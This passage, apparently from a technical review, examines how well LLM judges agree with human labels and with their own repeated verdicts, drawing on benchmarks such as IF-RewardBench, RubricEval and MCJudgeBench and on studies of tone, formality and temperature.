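An LLM judge's score depends on which label it is compared with. Under the majority label, a judge that passes answer B is correct and one that fails it is wrong, even though the second judge agrees with the teacher. The first judge agrees with two of the three individual verdicts (67%) and the second with one (33%). A judge that must answer yes or no cannot exceed 67% agreement with the individual verdicts on this item, so a score below 100% may partly reflect disagreement among the raters.

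Each approach suits some causes of disagreement better than others. Discussion can correct a misreading, but it can't prove that the parent is wrong to want a more challenging explanation. A sensible compromise would be to save each rater's first verdict and reason, correct only clear mistakes, and publish the remaining split next to the majority label. With three raters, the split on a single answer is too imprecise to mean much, but splits over hundreds of answers would show how much of a model's score is in dispute. Two models might both have an 80% pass rate, one almost entirely from unanimous verdicts and the other mostly from 2-to-1 votes. The second model's score would be much more likely to change with a new panel. Unanimous raters can still share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

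## How LLM judges compare with human labels

Researchers need human labels to test a judge, even though a different panel might have voted another way. Usually, people label whether each response meets each constraint. The judge then grades the same responses without seeing the labels, and the researchers measure how well its verdicts match. Two benchmarks from 2026, IF-RewardBench and RubricEval, test judges this way on many kinds of constraint, although language models produced RubricEval's labels and people checked only a sample.

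### Ranking responses and finding violations

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) contains 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 constraints each. For each instruction, one of 16 language models wrote eight responses, and the benchmark keeps 6,011 responses in total. Because the same model wrote all the responses to an instruction, a judge can't pick the better response just by recognising the better model. Two university students or graduates independently labelled whether each response met each constraint, and an inspector settled their disagreements. About a quarter of the instructions came from benchmarks with their own checking programs, and those programs supplied the labels instead.

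One response then beats another only if the labels show that it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more. For the vaccine request, an answer that meets all four constraints beats one that fails only the title constraint. An answer without a title and an answer over the word limit don't form a pair, because each meets a constraint that the other breaks. The judge grades every constraint yes or no, and a response's score is the share of its constraints graded yes. A Kendall correlation measures how well these scores match the labels' ordering of the pairs.

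Wen and colleagues tested 22 judges, 14 of which were general language models. The table shows five of these models next to the human baseline. A judge gets a high F1 score for violations only if it finds most violations and raises few false alarms.

| Judge | F1, constraints met | F1, violations | Ranking correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
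| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.801 | 0.151 | 0.094 |

The scores for met constraints differ little between judges because the responses met 74.6% of their constraints. A judge that passed everything would score about 0.85 in that column and 0 for violations. The weaker judges in the table come close to this, and a benchmark that used one of them would record many violated constraints as met.

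With ties excluded, Gemini 3 Pro ordered about 80% of the pairs correctly, and the human annotators about 88%. This gap is wider than the one for violations, probably because two responses from the same model often differ on only one constraint. If the judge misses that violation, they tie.

The human baseline came from people who had not worked on the labels but followed the same procedure, in which an inspector settled disagreements. Gemini 3 Pro was therefore compared with a small team, and one person working alone would probably have scored lower.

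The other eight judges were reward models, which are trained specifically to score or compare whole responses. They did much worse than the best general models, and none had a ranking correlation above 0.2.

Some errors arose because the judges and the labels differed on whose constraints applied. In 50 of the instructions, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) conflicts with the user's request. For example, the system prompt demands exactly one sentence in double quotation marks, and the user asks for at least two sentences in single ones. The labels are based only on the system prompt. When judges compared whole responses without a list of constraints, most of them preferred the response that obeyed the user. GLM-4.6, a large open model, had a correlation of −0.57 on these instructions, so it chose the wrong response far more often than chance. The judge and the labels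 disagreed even though a program could check every constraint in this example.

### Style and situation constraints

Wen and colleagues compared types of constraint using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures the correlation between yes-or-no verdicts and labels. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the labels, regardless of what share of the responses comply.

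LLM judges generally did better on numerical and format constraints. They did worst on style and situation constraints, where they also fell furthest behind people. Style covers genre, emotion, tone and narrative perspective. Situation covers scenarios and personas, such as answering as Churchill near the end of the Second World War. Neither definition mentions the reader, so it is unclear which results apply to a request to write for a nine-year-old.

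Subjectivity may not fully explain why LLM judges score lower on style and situation than on numbers and formats. Programs supplied some of the labels for numbers and formats, so those labels probably contain fewer mistakes, and any judge scores lower against labels with more mistakes. But the human annotators were scored against the same labels, and their scores fell less on style and situation. People may understand personas better than the models do. Or the annotators may have learned the same conventions from the same guidelines, which would help them match one another without making them better at judging whether a response sounds like Churchill.

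Wen and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no verdicts may suit subjective constraints badly and that judges need a finer scale. But rating scales can lower agreement. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation. On the turns where all five agreed, an LLM judge's agreement with them was 0.93 with yes-or-no answers and 0.63 with a rating scale.

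### What GPT-4o's 56% measures

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested judges on one rubric item at a time in *RUBRICEVAL*. They took 20,685 items that people had written or checked for earlier benchmarks, and had nine open models write the responses. Labelling every item by hand would have taken too long, so they used other language models in three steps.

1. Four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each graded a response's whole list of items at once. Pan and colleagues dropped every item on which all four agreed.
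2. The four models graded each remaining item separately and gave reasons. If they now agreed, the item went into the easy set.
3. If they still disagreed, two further models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the reasons and gave their own verdicts. If these two agreed, the item went into the hard set. Otherwise Pan and colleagues dropped it.

This left 3,486 judgements, 2,034 easy and 1,452 hard. GPT-4o, which many instruction-following benchmarks use as their judge, had a balanced accuracy of 84.41% on the easy set and 55.97% on the hard set. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of compliant responses that the judge passes and the share of violating responses that it fails, so guessing gives 50%. In the notation used earlier for correcting scores, it equals (s + 1 − f) ÷ 2, so GPT-4o's s − f was about 0.69 on the easy set and 0.12 on the hard set. With GPT-4o as the judge, a benchmark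 of only hard items would show about an eighth of the true gap between two models.

No ordinary benchmark consists of such items. Even the easy set contains only items on which four strong judges initially disagreed, and the two sets together make up about a sixth of the original items. If GPT-4o graded 95% of the other items correctly, its accuracy over all 20,685 would be about 91%. The true figure may be lower, since o3 and DeepSeek-R1 could not settle some of those other items, but it is certainly not close to 56%.

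The selection also affects how the judges compare with one another. At least one of the four labelling models had contradicted the final label on every hard item, so the four could not have averaged more than 75% on these items in that round. Two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1, were also tested as judges and scored 55.65% and 63.08%. o3 scored highest, at 84.81%, but it had helped to write the labels. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.04% without taking part in the labelling, so the hard labels reflect more than o3's own verdicts.

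Two annotators checked a random sample of 160 items and discussed those on which they differed. Their labels matched the automatic ones 85.0% of the time (kappa 0.702). If the annotators were right, a perfect judge would also match only about 85% of the automatic labels, and a judge could score higher by sharing the labelling models' mistakes. Pan and colleagues say the automatic labels sometimes seemed more objective than the annotators'. That may be true when an annotator miscounts a list, but it is less clear what a more objective verdict on a friendly tone would be.

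### Why the two benchmarks disagree about tone

RubricEval sorts its items into 13 types, and its results for tone look quite different from those of IF-RewardBench. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four judges on five of the types and on all items.

| Type of rubric item | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style and tone | 79.4 | 87.0 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
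| Role or persona | 71.1 | 81.6 | 72.0 | 77.6 |
| Quality requirements | 74.8 | 83.2 | 72.5 | 75.2 |
| Quantity limits | 78.6 | 86.6 | 68.7 | 88.6 |
| Format and structure | 75.9 | 86.1 | 66.8 | 84.9 |
| All items | 77.5 | 86.2 | 71.2 | 81.4 |

Three of the four judges were more accurate on style and tone than on items in general. GPT-4o scored 10 points higher on style and tone than on quantity limits. Only o3-mini shows the pattern expected from IF-RewardBench. Persona items were hard in both benchmarks, although GPT-4o did slightly better on them than on other items.

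The two benchmarks use different measures, and that alone could produce a reversal. Suppose 90 of 100 responses have the requested tone, and a judge passes 88 of them but also passes 8 of the 10 that lack it. Its accuracy is 90%, but its MCC is only 0.27 because it misses most of the violations. Suppose the same judge also checks 100 responses against word limits. Half comply, and it grades 43 of the 50 in each group correctly. Its accuracy is lower, at 86%, but its MCC is 0.72. The judge would look better at tone if measured by accuracy, but better at counting if measured by MCC. Whether this happened in RubricEval depends on how many of its tone items the responses met.

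The source of the labels may matter too. If language models apply similar standards for a friendly tone, a judge will agree more often with labels written by other language models than with labels written by people. The human check covered 160 items across 13 types, or about a dozen per type, which is too few to rule this out for tone.

Item selection is probably the strongest explanation. RubricEval includes a word limit only if four strong models disagreed about it, which rarely happens unless the count is awkward, such as when a hyphenated word could count as one word or two. It therefore leaves out the simple cases, where judges do well. It also leaves out the tone items on which even o3 and DeepSeek-R1 disagreed. So RubricEval compares difficult counting with tone items that language models could eventually agree on, while IF-RewardBench includes simple counting. IF-RewardBench is the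 better guide to how judges perform on each type in everyday use, though it also discards some ambiguous cases.

The difficulty of persona items also seems to depend on how much the judge can check. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), three people and an LLM judge graded 100 pairs of responses with the same rubric. Agreement was high on whether a response embodied its assigned persona, for which the persona's description gave them something definite to check. Agreement was lowest on style, including whether the register was appropriate, where the people also agreed poorly with one another. RubricEval's example of a persona item, a "painfully shy 11 year old girl", gives a judge much less to check.

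### How dropping ambiguous cases raises agreement

Wen and colleagues discarded instructions with ambiguous or unreasonable constraints before anyone wrote a response. After the labelling, two annotators checked every pair of responses and rejected any pair in which, for example, both responses broke a constraint but one broke it less badly. Only the pairs that both annotators accepted stayed in the benchmark. These made up 71.2% of the total, which implies that about 3,700 pairs were removed.

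This process would very likely have filtered out answer B. If one annotator agreed with the teacher and the other with the parent, they would not both accept that answer A is better for a nine-year-old.

Filtering out disputed pairs can have a large effect on a judge's score. Suppose a judge orders 90% of the clear pairs correctly and agrees with a given annotator on half of the disputed ones. With 71 clear pairs and 29 disputed ones, it would score 78% on all 100 pairs and 90% after filtering. It is reasonable to measure how well a judge does when people agree on the answer, but a developer who uses the judge on real requests will also get its verdicts on disputed cases.

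Filtering also makes the labels look more reliable. The two annotators who first labelled each response agreed on 92% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.67. In a later round of checking, agreement with the final labels was 95% and kappa was 0.87, which Wen and colleagues describe as almost perfect. This later comparison was not independent, because the annotators could see the earlier verdicts and the reasons for them, and their corrections went into the final labels.

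Much of the rise in kappa from 0.67 to 0.87 probably comes from a lower pass rate rather than better agreement. If both sides of each comparison passed about the same share of constraints, the published figures imply a pass rate of about 86% in the first round and 74% in the later one. The pass rate would fall because the benchmark drops responses that belong to no pair, including sets in which all eight responses met every constraint. Kappa tends to be lower when one verdict is much more common than the other. At the later pass rate, the original 92% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.79, so the change in pass rate could explain more than half of the increase.

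In other studies, judges scored higher where the human labelers agreed with each other. In the study of conversations with five labels per turn, the judge's performance rose with the number of people who agreed, but all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined how chatbots react when a user disagrees with them. Its judge, Llama 3.3 70B, matched an expert's labels 82.2% of the time overall. Where two human annotators agreed, it matched them on 84% to 96% of the responses for most of the qualities it graded.

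The exception was a question with four possible answers about what became of the chatbot's original claim. Even when both people agreed on an answer, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. Merging the four answers into two (the chatbot kept its claim or dropped it) raised the match to 85.2%. So agreement between people doesn't guarantee that a judge will match their answers, and merging answers can hide a distinction that people make reliably but the judge doesn't.

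### Difficulty and fit to the reader

To grade an audience constraint, a judge has to decide whether a text suits its intended reader, but some judges seem to grade only the text. In *German4All*, Anschütz, Pham and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rewrite German Wikipedia paragraphs at five levels, where level 1 is for people with reading difficulties, level 3 for the general public and level 5 for academics. People and an LLM judge rated each version as too easy, a bit too easy, appropriate, a bit too complicated or too complicated for its intended level.

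The judge, Google's Gemma 3 27B, tended to rate the level 1 texts as too easy and the level 5 texts as too complicated. Anschütz and colleagues conclude that it was rating absolute complexity. A text for people with reading difficulties should be very easy, and a text for academics may be as complicated as its subject requires. For the vaccine request, a judge with this bias might mark answer A down for being easy, which is what the teacher likes about it. It might also mark down a good immunology article written for immunologists.

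The readability tests would not reveal this error, because they checked only the order of the texts. A model trained on this judge's verdicts would probably learn to write for the middle of the scale.

The human ratings are a weak standard here. Sixteen German speakers, in groups of at least three, rated the versions of 15 paragraphs. Their Krippendorff's alpha on the question of fit averaged 0.09, barely above chance. It rose to 0.45 when Anschütz and colleagues counted neighbouring answers, such as "too easy" and "a bit too easy", as agreement. Some of the low figure comes from the kappa paradox, in which alpha can be low despite frequent agreement because most ratings are the same, in this case "appropriate". In the group with the lowest alpha, −0.16, all three raters gave the same rating to 66% of the texts.

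The human raters also had an advantage over the judge because they saw all five versions of a paragraph in order of difficulty, so they could tell which was meant to be the easiest. The judge received a description of the five levels but saw only one version at a time, and some of its apparent confusion might disappear if it saw the others. The raters were well educated, so nobody from the intended readership of level 1 judged whether those texts were too easy.

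The judge's ratings were still somewhat informative. Two German speakers had corrected 150 of the paragraphs and recorded which ones needed a change of difficulty. The judge's ratings correlated with those corrections at 0.34, compared with 0.19 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.07 for Phi-4, a smaller Microsoft model. For this test, Anschütz and colleagues treated "a bit too easy" and "a bit too complicated" as acceptable, which removes much of the error at the two ends of the scale.

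LLM judges and people can also interpret an ordinary instruction differently. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), people and an LLM judge rated how closely a text followed its prompt. In 176 cases, the judge rated the relation as strong and the people rated it as weak. One prompt was "Explain a belief", and the text defined the word "belief". The judge accepted this, but the people thought it failed the instruction, presumably because they expected an explanation of a particular belief. Apart from this kind of mismatch, the judge agreed with people about as well as it did on the paper's other criteria.

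### When judges agree only with each other

Some studies of suitability for young people compare LLM judges with other LLM judges. In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026) told six language models that the user was a teenager and asked for things such as film recommendations. An LLM judge decided whether each reply was appropriate. To validate the judge, the researchers had three models (Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5) grade the same set of replies. The three agreed 85.3% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.694.

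The agreement among the three models shows that the verdicts don't depend much on which model gives them, but not that parents or teenagers would agree with them. All three judges used the same prompt, which settles most of the difficult questions in advance by counting any recommendation rated R or TV-MA as inappropriate and any refusal as appropriate. Much of the agreement may simply come from the models having the same information about film ratings.

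If the three judges applied the ratings perfectly and parents disagreed with the ratings for one film in five, the judges would agree with each other 100% of the time and with the parents 80% of the time. Some parents would let a 17-year-old watch an R-rated war film, and others would object to a film with a milder rating. A teenager who was refused a film would be unlikely to call the reply suitable. Misra and colleagues also wrote a version of the prompt for children aged 4 to 12. That version rules out anything rated PG-13 but otherwise applies the same standard to a preschooler and a sixth grader.

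The study's main finding is that, under its fixed rules, 80% of Qwen3.5-27B's replies to ordinary requests for films and series were inappropriate for a teenager, even though none of its replies to requests about sex, alcohol or drugs were. The rules make this finding easier to interpret because a reader can check the ratings of the recommended films. But they also make a subjective constraint nearly objective, so the kappa of 0.694 is weak evidence of how well the same models would judge whether an explanation suits a nine-year-old.

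### Formality: 89% overall, 55% on informal texts

An LLM judge can agree with people on most texts and still have a serious bias, even when grading formality, one of the simpler aspects of tone. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's formality labels with the consensus of human annotators on 100 texts. The judge agreed with the annotators on 89% of the texts overall, but it matched 99% of their formal labels and only 55% of their informal ones.

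The effect of this error depends on what the user requested. If the constraint is to write formally, the judge passes 99% of the responses that comply and 45% of those that don't. If the constraint is to write informally, it passes 55% of the responses that comply and 1% of those that don't. A model that complies with each constraint 80% of the time would score about 88% on the first and 44% on the second. The judge's error would lead a developer who saw those scores to conclude wrongly that the model can't write informally.

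The 55% is imprecise, since most of the 100 texts were formal. The labels were also uncertain. The two human annotators agreed on 87% of the texts, but their kappa was only 0.31, partly because one label was much more common than the other. People may also have been unsure about some of the texts the judge got wrong.

Judges do far better on clearer examples. *Casual as an Anchor* (2026) tested GPT-4o on sentences from a formality dataset, keeping only those with very high or very low scores, on which annotators had largely agreed. GPT-4o scored 97.6% on the informal sentences and 100% on the formal ones. The judges, prompts and texts all differ from those of Zhou and colleagues, so the gap between 55% and 97.6% can't be attributed to the filtering alone. Testing on the extremes also reveals little about how well judges grade texts near the middle of the scale, such as the emails a model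 writes when asked to be "slightly informal".

An LLM judge's agreement with people also varies by language. In *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of 30 texts in each of four languages. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.80 in German, 0.77 in English, 0.47 in Hebrew and 0.37 in Russian. With 30 texts, the 95% confidence interval for Russian runs from about 0.01 to 0.64, so the order of the languages is uncertain. In Hebrew, people agreed with each other more than the judge agreed with them (0.62 against 0.47).

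The paper attributes the lower correlations to noise rather than bias because the judge's average rating was within 0.10 of the human average in every language. But similar averages don't rule out bias, because a judge that consistently rates formal texts too low and informal ones too high can still have the right average.

### What counts as matching people

Researchers often conclude that an LLM judge is as good as a person because it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. This comparison can favour the judge. For example, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos compared their judge of short stories with their human annotators' combined verdict, but compared the annotators with one another individually.

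| Quality of the story | Two people agreed | Judge agreed with the combined verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Genre | 80.6% | 82.7% |
| Tone | 84.6% | 81.7% |
| Style | 89.3% | 91.7% |

(The human agreement of 91.6% given earlier for this study also covers simpler checks, such as whether a story is complete. For genre, tone and style alone, the average is 84.8%.)

A combined verdict contains fewer errors than one person's, so it is easier to match, which may explain why the judge appears to do better than people on genre and style. Suppose three people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, independently. Any two of them agree 82% of the time, while their majority is right 97% of the time. A judge with the same 90% accuracy would agree with the majority 88% of the time. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos point out this effect themselves. To remove it, researchers can compare the judge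 with single annotators, or compare each annotator with the combined verdict of the others.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) compared its judge with individual annotators. Its rubric describes undesirable chatbot behaviour, and six people each labelled whether 30 replies were examples of it, with two people per reply. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.76 between pairs of annotators. With only 90 replies, a difference of 0.05 could easily be chance, so on this rubric the judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

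Even the strongest models don't always agree well with human labels on subjective questions. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), frontier models judged whether AI agents had disclosed information they should have kept private, and whether they had left out information they should have included. The models' average kappa with the researchers' carefully checked labels was 0.45 for disclosures and 0.29 for omissions.

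GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which *EUDAIMONIA* also tested, are among the most recent judges in these comparisons, and no well-known comparison with human labels uses a judge released since mid-2026. Newer models will probably find more violations than Gemini 3 Pro did, since stronger models did better throughout IF-RewardBench. However, Wen and colleagues found that responses from stronger models are harder to grade, so some of the improvement may disappear as the responses improve too. A stronger judge also can't fix low agreement among the human labelers, such as an alpha of 0.09.

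## What happens when the same judgement is repeated

An evaluator can check whether a judge is consistent without human labels, by asking for a verdict on the same response repeatedly and counting how often it changes. Comparing the judge with people requires human labels, which cost money and are open to dispute for a constraint like "suitable for a nine-year-old".

### Rerun, reword or replace

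An evaluator can repeat the judgement of answer B by rerunning the judge with the same prompt, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning, or giving the prompt to a different model. Answer B stays the same, so any change in the verdict comes from the grading.

How often a judge repeats its verdict depends heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable next word, so identical prompts should get identical replies. At temperature 1 it picks among the likely words in proportion to their probability. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Some variation remains even at 0, probably because providers process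 many requests together and tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely words ranks first.

Studies also measure repeat agreement in different ways, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing which measure it uses. Suppose a judge passes answer B in seven runs out of ten. Then 70% of the runs match the majority verdict. The ten runs form 45 pairs, of which only 24, or 53%, agree. A third measure asks whether all ten runs gave the same verdict, and by that measure answer B counts as unstable. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses pairs, judging each criterion five times and averaging agreement over the ten pairs.

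### Steady verdicts with changing reasons

The highest repeat agreement comes from a study of personnel documents, *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026). Four language models each wrote performance reviews for 50 invented employees and career statements for 30 more, 320 texts in all. The models ranged from a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters to Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. The same four models then judged every text 90 times at temperature 0. For each rubric item, the judge wrote a brief justification and then answered yes or no. Sixteen items were objective, such as a word limit, and 14 were subjective, such as a constructive tone.

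On the subjective items, the runs agreed 99.98% of the time for the reviews and 99.99% for the career statements. Twelve of the 14 items had perfect agreement. Agreement was slightly lower on the objective items, at 99.88% and 99.30%. An objective constraint has a settled answer, but a judge may still be bad at finding it. Language models don't process text word by word, so they tend to estimate a word count, and the estimate can be above the limit in one run and below it in another.

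Shergadwala also measured how often a judge gave the same reason for its verdict. The table shows some of the results.

| Rubric item | Type | Verdicts agreed | Reasons matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required opening phrase | Objective | 99.77% | 99% |
| At most 500 words | Objective | 99.99% | 30% |
| At most 200 words | Objective | 99.57% | 19% |
| Punchy slogan | Subjective | 99.95% | 83% |
| Constructive tone | Subjective | 100% | 71% |
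| Motivational tone | Subjective | 100% | 47% |
| Professional yet accessible | Subjective | 100% | 36% |
| Action-oriented | Subjective | 100% | 35% |

Reason stability, shown in the last column, is the share of the 90 runs whose justifications fell into the largest group of similar justifications. To form the groups, a program first shortened each justification. For a word limit it kept only the number the judge had stated, and for a subjective item it removed the sentence's punctuation and most common words. A small language model then turned each shortened justification into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a clustering program grouped the justifications whose lists were almost identical.

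"Almost identical" is a very strict standard. Shergadwala chose the threshold so that the program would separate "155" from "156", then applied the same threshold to prose. A judge that wrote "the language is formal but clear" in one run and "the tone is professional and easy to follow" in the next could count as having changed its reason. Some of the 36% for "professional yet accessible" probably reflects paraphrase, but the study doesn't show how much.

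A real change of reason doesn't always undermine the verdict either. When judges explained why a statement was action-oriented, they cited "transform" in one run and "lead" in another, and both may be good evidence. A teacher who rejects answer B twice might object to "antibodies" the first time and "memory cells" the second. Similarly, if a text has about 250 words and the limit is 500, estimates of 230 and 270 are both wrong, but both support the correct verdict. Wrong counts do more harm near the limit, where they can change the verdict, and in an audit, where somebody may rely on the stated count.

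The study's lack of human labels is a more serious limit. A judge that answered yes to everything would have 100% repeat agreement, and Shergadwala suggests that some judges may have kept to a default yes. Many of the verdicts were probably easy as well, because a modern language model asked for a constructive performance review will rarely write a destructive one. The paper attributes its occasional low kappas to high pass rates.

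Repeated runs can agree on a rubric item even when the item is faulty. In one case, the original instruction told the writing model to focus on behaviour and results "rather than personality traits". The rubric item asks whether the summary accounts for personality traits, so a yes seems to reward what the instruction ruled out. Gemini 3 Pro had drafted the rubric and human experts had reviewed it. All the judges' runs agreed on this item, so the question's reversal could not be detected from the agreement figures.

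### Why other studies found unstable judges

Two other studies suggest that LLM judges are far less consistent. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each with random sampling. On MT-Bench, a collection of two-turn conversations, the judge chose the better of two chatbots or declared a tie. Agreement between a judge's own runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.507 for a smaller model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and 0.563 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

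In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 86% of the runs matched the judge's most common verdict for the pair, but consistency varied widely between pairs. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict every time on eight pairs, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten. On another eight pairs, each judge went against its most common verdict in more than 20% of runs. On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1-mini did so in 56% of runs, which was possible because a tie was a third option.

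The two studies' results are closer than their headline figures suggest. A rerun would probably change more verdicts than the one in seven or so that Yagubyan infers from the 14% of runs outside the majority, because the first run may have been the unusual one. If every pair had a 14% minority, two runs would differ 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 24% of the time. The changes were concentrated in about half of the pairs, so the real figure is probably nearer 20%, meaning two runs would agree about 80% of the time. For Qwen3 on MT-Bench, two runs would agree about 74% of the time if every non-unanimous case split two to one.

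That still leaves a large gap to the 99.9% for the personnel documents. Temperature explains much of it. When Yagubyan repeated the comparisons at temperature 0, the share of runs outside the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. (The main experiment shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so some of the changes may be order effects, which the next section covers.)

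How well a judge agrees with itself also depends on the task and the quality being judged. Haldar and Hockenmaier also asked their judges to decide, yes or no, whether a summary was factually consistent with its article. Alpha was higher for every judge, at 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79. When the judges instead rated summaries from 1 to 5, two of them repeated their scores for coherence and factual consistency fairly well, but all three had very low repeat agreement on the fluency of the same summaries.

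The share of easy cases probably explains most of the remaining gap. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers that were hard to separate, and the judges gave the two sides average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Suppose a judge always passes explanations that clearly suit a nine-year-old and passes borderline ones 60% of the time. Two runs will agree on 52% of the borderline explanations (0.6² + 0.4²). Overall repeat agreement for this same judge is 99% if 2% of the test set is borderline, and 76% if half of it is.

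Some direct evidence supports this explanation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a model that returns the probability that a response meets a criterion. Over five passes through one dataset, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, all on cases with an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. An ordinary LLM judge in the same study repeated 71 of 82 verdicts, or 86.6%.

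The studies don't show that subjective constraints are less stable in general. In Yagubyan's test, writing was among the less stable categories, but so were coding and reasoning, and role-play was among the most stable. With only two to four questions in each category, the differences were not statistically significant.

Setting the temperature to 0 would make almost any of these judges look better without necessarily improving its verdicts. Haldar and Hockenmaier compared the judges' yes-or-no verdicts on summaries with human labels. Qwen3's balanced accuracy was 79.4% for an average run with sampling and 79.2% without it. They conclude that switching off sampling hurts performance, but for all three judges the drop was no larger than the typical variation between runs, so it is safer to say that accuracy stayed about the same. Switching off sampling also hides the noise, because a judge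 that would give a verdict in 60% of sampled runs now gives it every time.

### Repeating verdicts on single constraints

In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested judgements of whether a response meets a constraint, rather than comparisons between two chatbots. They took 141 instructions with 653 constraints from InFoBench and ComplexBench, and had a small Qwen model write the responses because a stronger one would have met nearly every constraint. Human annotators labelled 555 constraints as met, 33 as partly met and 65 as violated. Three annotators labelled the same tenth of the instructions, and their agreement had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88.

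Seven language models then judged the responses, four of them both with and without reasoning (working through the problem at length before answering), for 11 set-ups in total. At temperature 0, the judges gave the right label for 77% to 86% of the constraints. A judge that always answered yes would have scored 85%, higher than eight of the 11 set-ups. The benchmark therefore also reports macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three labels and so gives the 33 partly met constraints as much weight as the 555 that were met. On this measure, the always-yes judge would get about 0.31, while the real judges got 0.44 to 0.64. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning scored highest.

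Judges were weakest on partial compliance. Most labelled partly met constraints "yes" more often than "partial". In benchmarks that allow no partial credit, such as InFoBench, each of these "yes" labels would be a false pass. Such a judge might pass an explanation for a nine-year-old that is mostly simple but depends on one paragraph the child can't follow.

Lee, Koh and colleagues ran each judge five times at temperature 1 and counted the constraints whose label changed at least once. The share ranged from 2.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning to 35.4% for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small open model. This is the strictest way to measure repeat agreement. When only two runs were compared, the labels differed on 1.6% of constraints for Haiku and 18.1% for Llama.

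Reasoning improved macro-F1 for all four models that could switch it on and off, but it made three of them less stable.

| Judge | Macro-F1, no reasoning | Macro-F1, reasoning | Labels that changed, no reasoning | Labels that changed, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.607 | 0.637 | 5.7% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.592 | 0.616 | 9.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.585 | 0.603 | 2.9% | 14.1% |
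| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.518 | 0.569 | 7.4% | 14.8% |

A developer who chose a set-up by repeat agreement alone would pick Haiku without reasoning, even though Haiku gives better labels with reasoning. A plausible explanation is that the judge answers yes by default when it doesn't reason, which makes it consistent but causes it to miss violations. Reasoning would then make it look for problems, and at temperature 1 it might find one in some runs but not in others.

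The benchmark also sorts constraints by type, and its "style" type covers tone, register, persona and requests such as "beginner-friendly". This is closer to the nine-year-old example than the categories in most other tests of judges. The appendix charts the stability of each type and lists two as the least stable when the prompt or the response changes form: faithfulness to the given text, and factual correctness or plausibility. It does not list style as a problem. This is consistent with the steady verdicts on tone in the personnel documents, but it is weak evidence because only 51 constraints count as style. At a typical 6% rate of change, about three of them would change label, too few to compare style with other types.

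### Rewording the prompt

Two developers who ask a judge "Is this suitable for a nine-year-old?" and "Could a child of nine follow this?" would hope for the same verdicts. Yagubyan compared two prompts with the same meaning on ten of the question pairs. One began by telling the judge it was impartial, and the other asked it to be fair and unbiased and added step-by-step instructions. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in five of 20 cases.

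Some of those changes may be ordinary noise. If a judge prefers one answer 55% of the time, the majority over 20 runs can easily switch even when the prompt stays the same. *JudgeSense* (2026) therefore compares each judge's agreement across two wordings with its agreement when the same wording is repeated. It tested 25 judges, using 880 items from four tasks. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the one with ordered ratings and by no more than 0.057 on the others. A new wording may shift a judge's threshold between a 3 and a 4 more than its threshold for a pass.

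Even the layout of a prompt can change verdicts. Lee, Koh and colleagues kept the wording of each constraint but changed the list's order or formatting, or the order of the prompt's sections. At temperature 0, this changed between 2.9% and 10.5% of the labels. In six of the 11 set-ups, a new layout changed more labels than a rerun at temperature 1, when both are measured by comparing pairs of runs. GPT-5.2 without reasoning, for instance, changed 9.0% of its labels after a change of layout and 4.5% between reruns. A judge that gives nearly identical labels each time it sees the same prompt at temperature 0 may still change them when the layout changes.

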